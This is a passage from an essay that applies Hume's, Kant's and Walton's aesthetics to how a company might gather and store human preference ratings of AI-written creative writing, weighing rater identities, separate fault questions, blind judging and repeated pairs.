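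Karim's own experiment is a poor test of Hume's theory. Karim asked 117 Americans who had used AI to rate an explanation of an economic concept, an email to a manager and some travel advice. A single factor explained 63% of the variation in their ratings, and clarity and prose quality contributed to it almost equally. Karim concludes that users don't separate beauty from function, but few people read travel advice for its beauty. Karim also takes varied ratings as a sign that taste is subjective or depends on context. Hume expected unqualified people to disagree, so their disagreement doesn't count against his standard. The phrase "industrializing Hume's standard" fits the Writing Quality project better, since its editors were at least practised writers.

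### Choices that don't depend on one account

A company that is unsure which account is right can store every verdict with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. With the 130 separate choices between the ghost stories, it could later work out the label for critics, for readers or for each individual, which it couldn't do from averages. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the preferences of 101 people and found two broad groups. One was mostly non-experts, who cared about readability and rich language, and the other was mostly experts, who cared more about themes and emotional development. Each person had judged only one of five collections of stories, so some of the difference may come from the stories and rating scales. Keeping identities is expensive, because each person has to rate many pairs before a pattern emerges, and the company must protect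 what amounts to a profile of someone's taste. A realist would accept the records but object if the company used them to give people more of the bad writing they like.

The company can also record checkable faults separately from preferences, for example by asking whether and where a story contradicts itself and, as a separate question, which story the rater would rather read. Coyne recommends splitting ratings this way so that a company can choose different raters for each part. Saakyan and colleagues' results give another reason to split them. An AI judge's scores for original phrasing correlated with the preferences of both experts and the crowd, but its scores for whether phrases made sense correlated only with the crowd's. Separate questions take longer to answer, and whoever writes them has to decide in advance what to ask about. Zou and Xu, whom Spangher and colleagues quote, object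 that good creative work may have merits no evaluator anticipated, so raters should still give an overall verdict. A Kantian would want them to give it first, because looking for faults could spoil the pleasure they are supposed to judge by.

The company can collect verdicts both before and after revealing who wrote the stories. This requires an extra question, but the company then needn't decide whether the effect of origin is a prejudice. People who agree with Walton would object that the first verdict may be worthless, because raters may have judged the story in the wrong category.

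Finally, the company can show raters some pairs twice and let them answer "neither". Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu note that forcing people to choose between two bad outputs doesn't help a model improve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often give answers without a settled opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of judgments about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating one pair in ten would use about 9% of the budget on pairs already rated, and "neither" answers would leave the company with fewer labels. A Humean would object to dismissing everyone who changes their mind, since a second reading is supposed to be better than the first, so the company should ask these raters what they noticed the second time.
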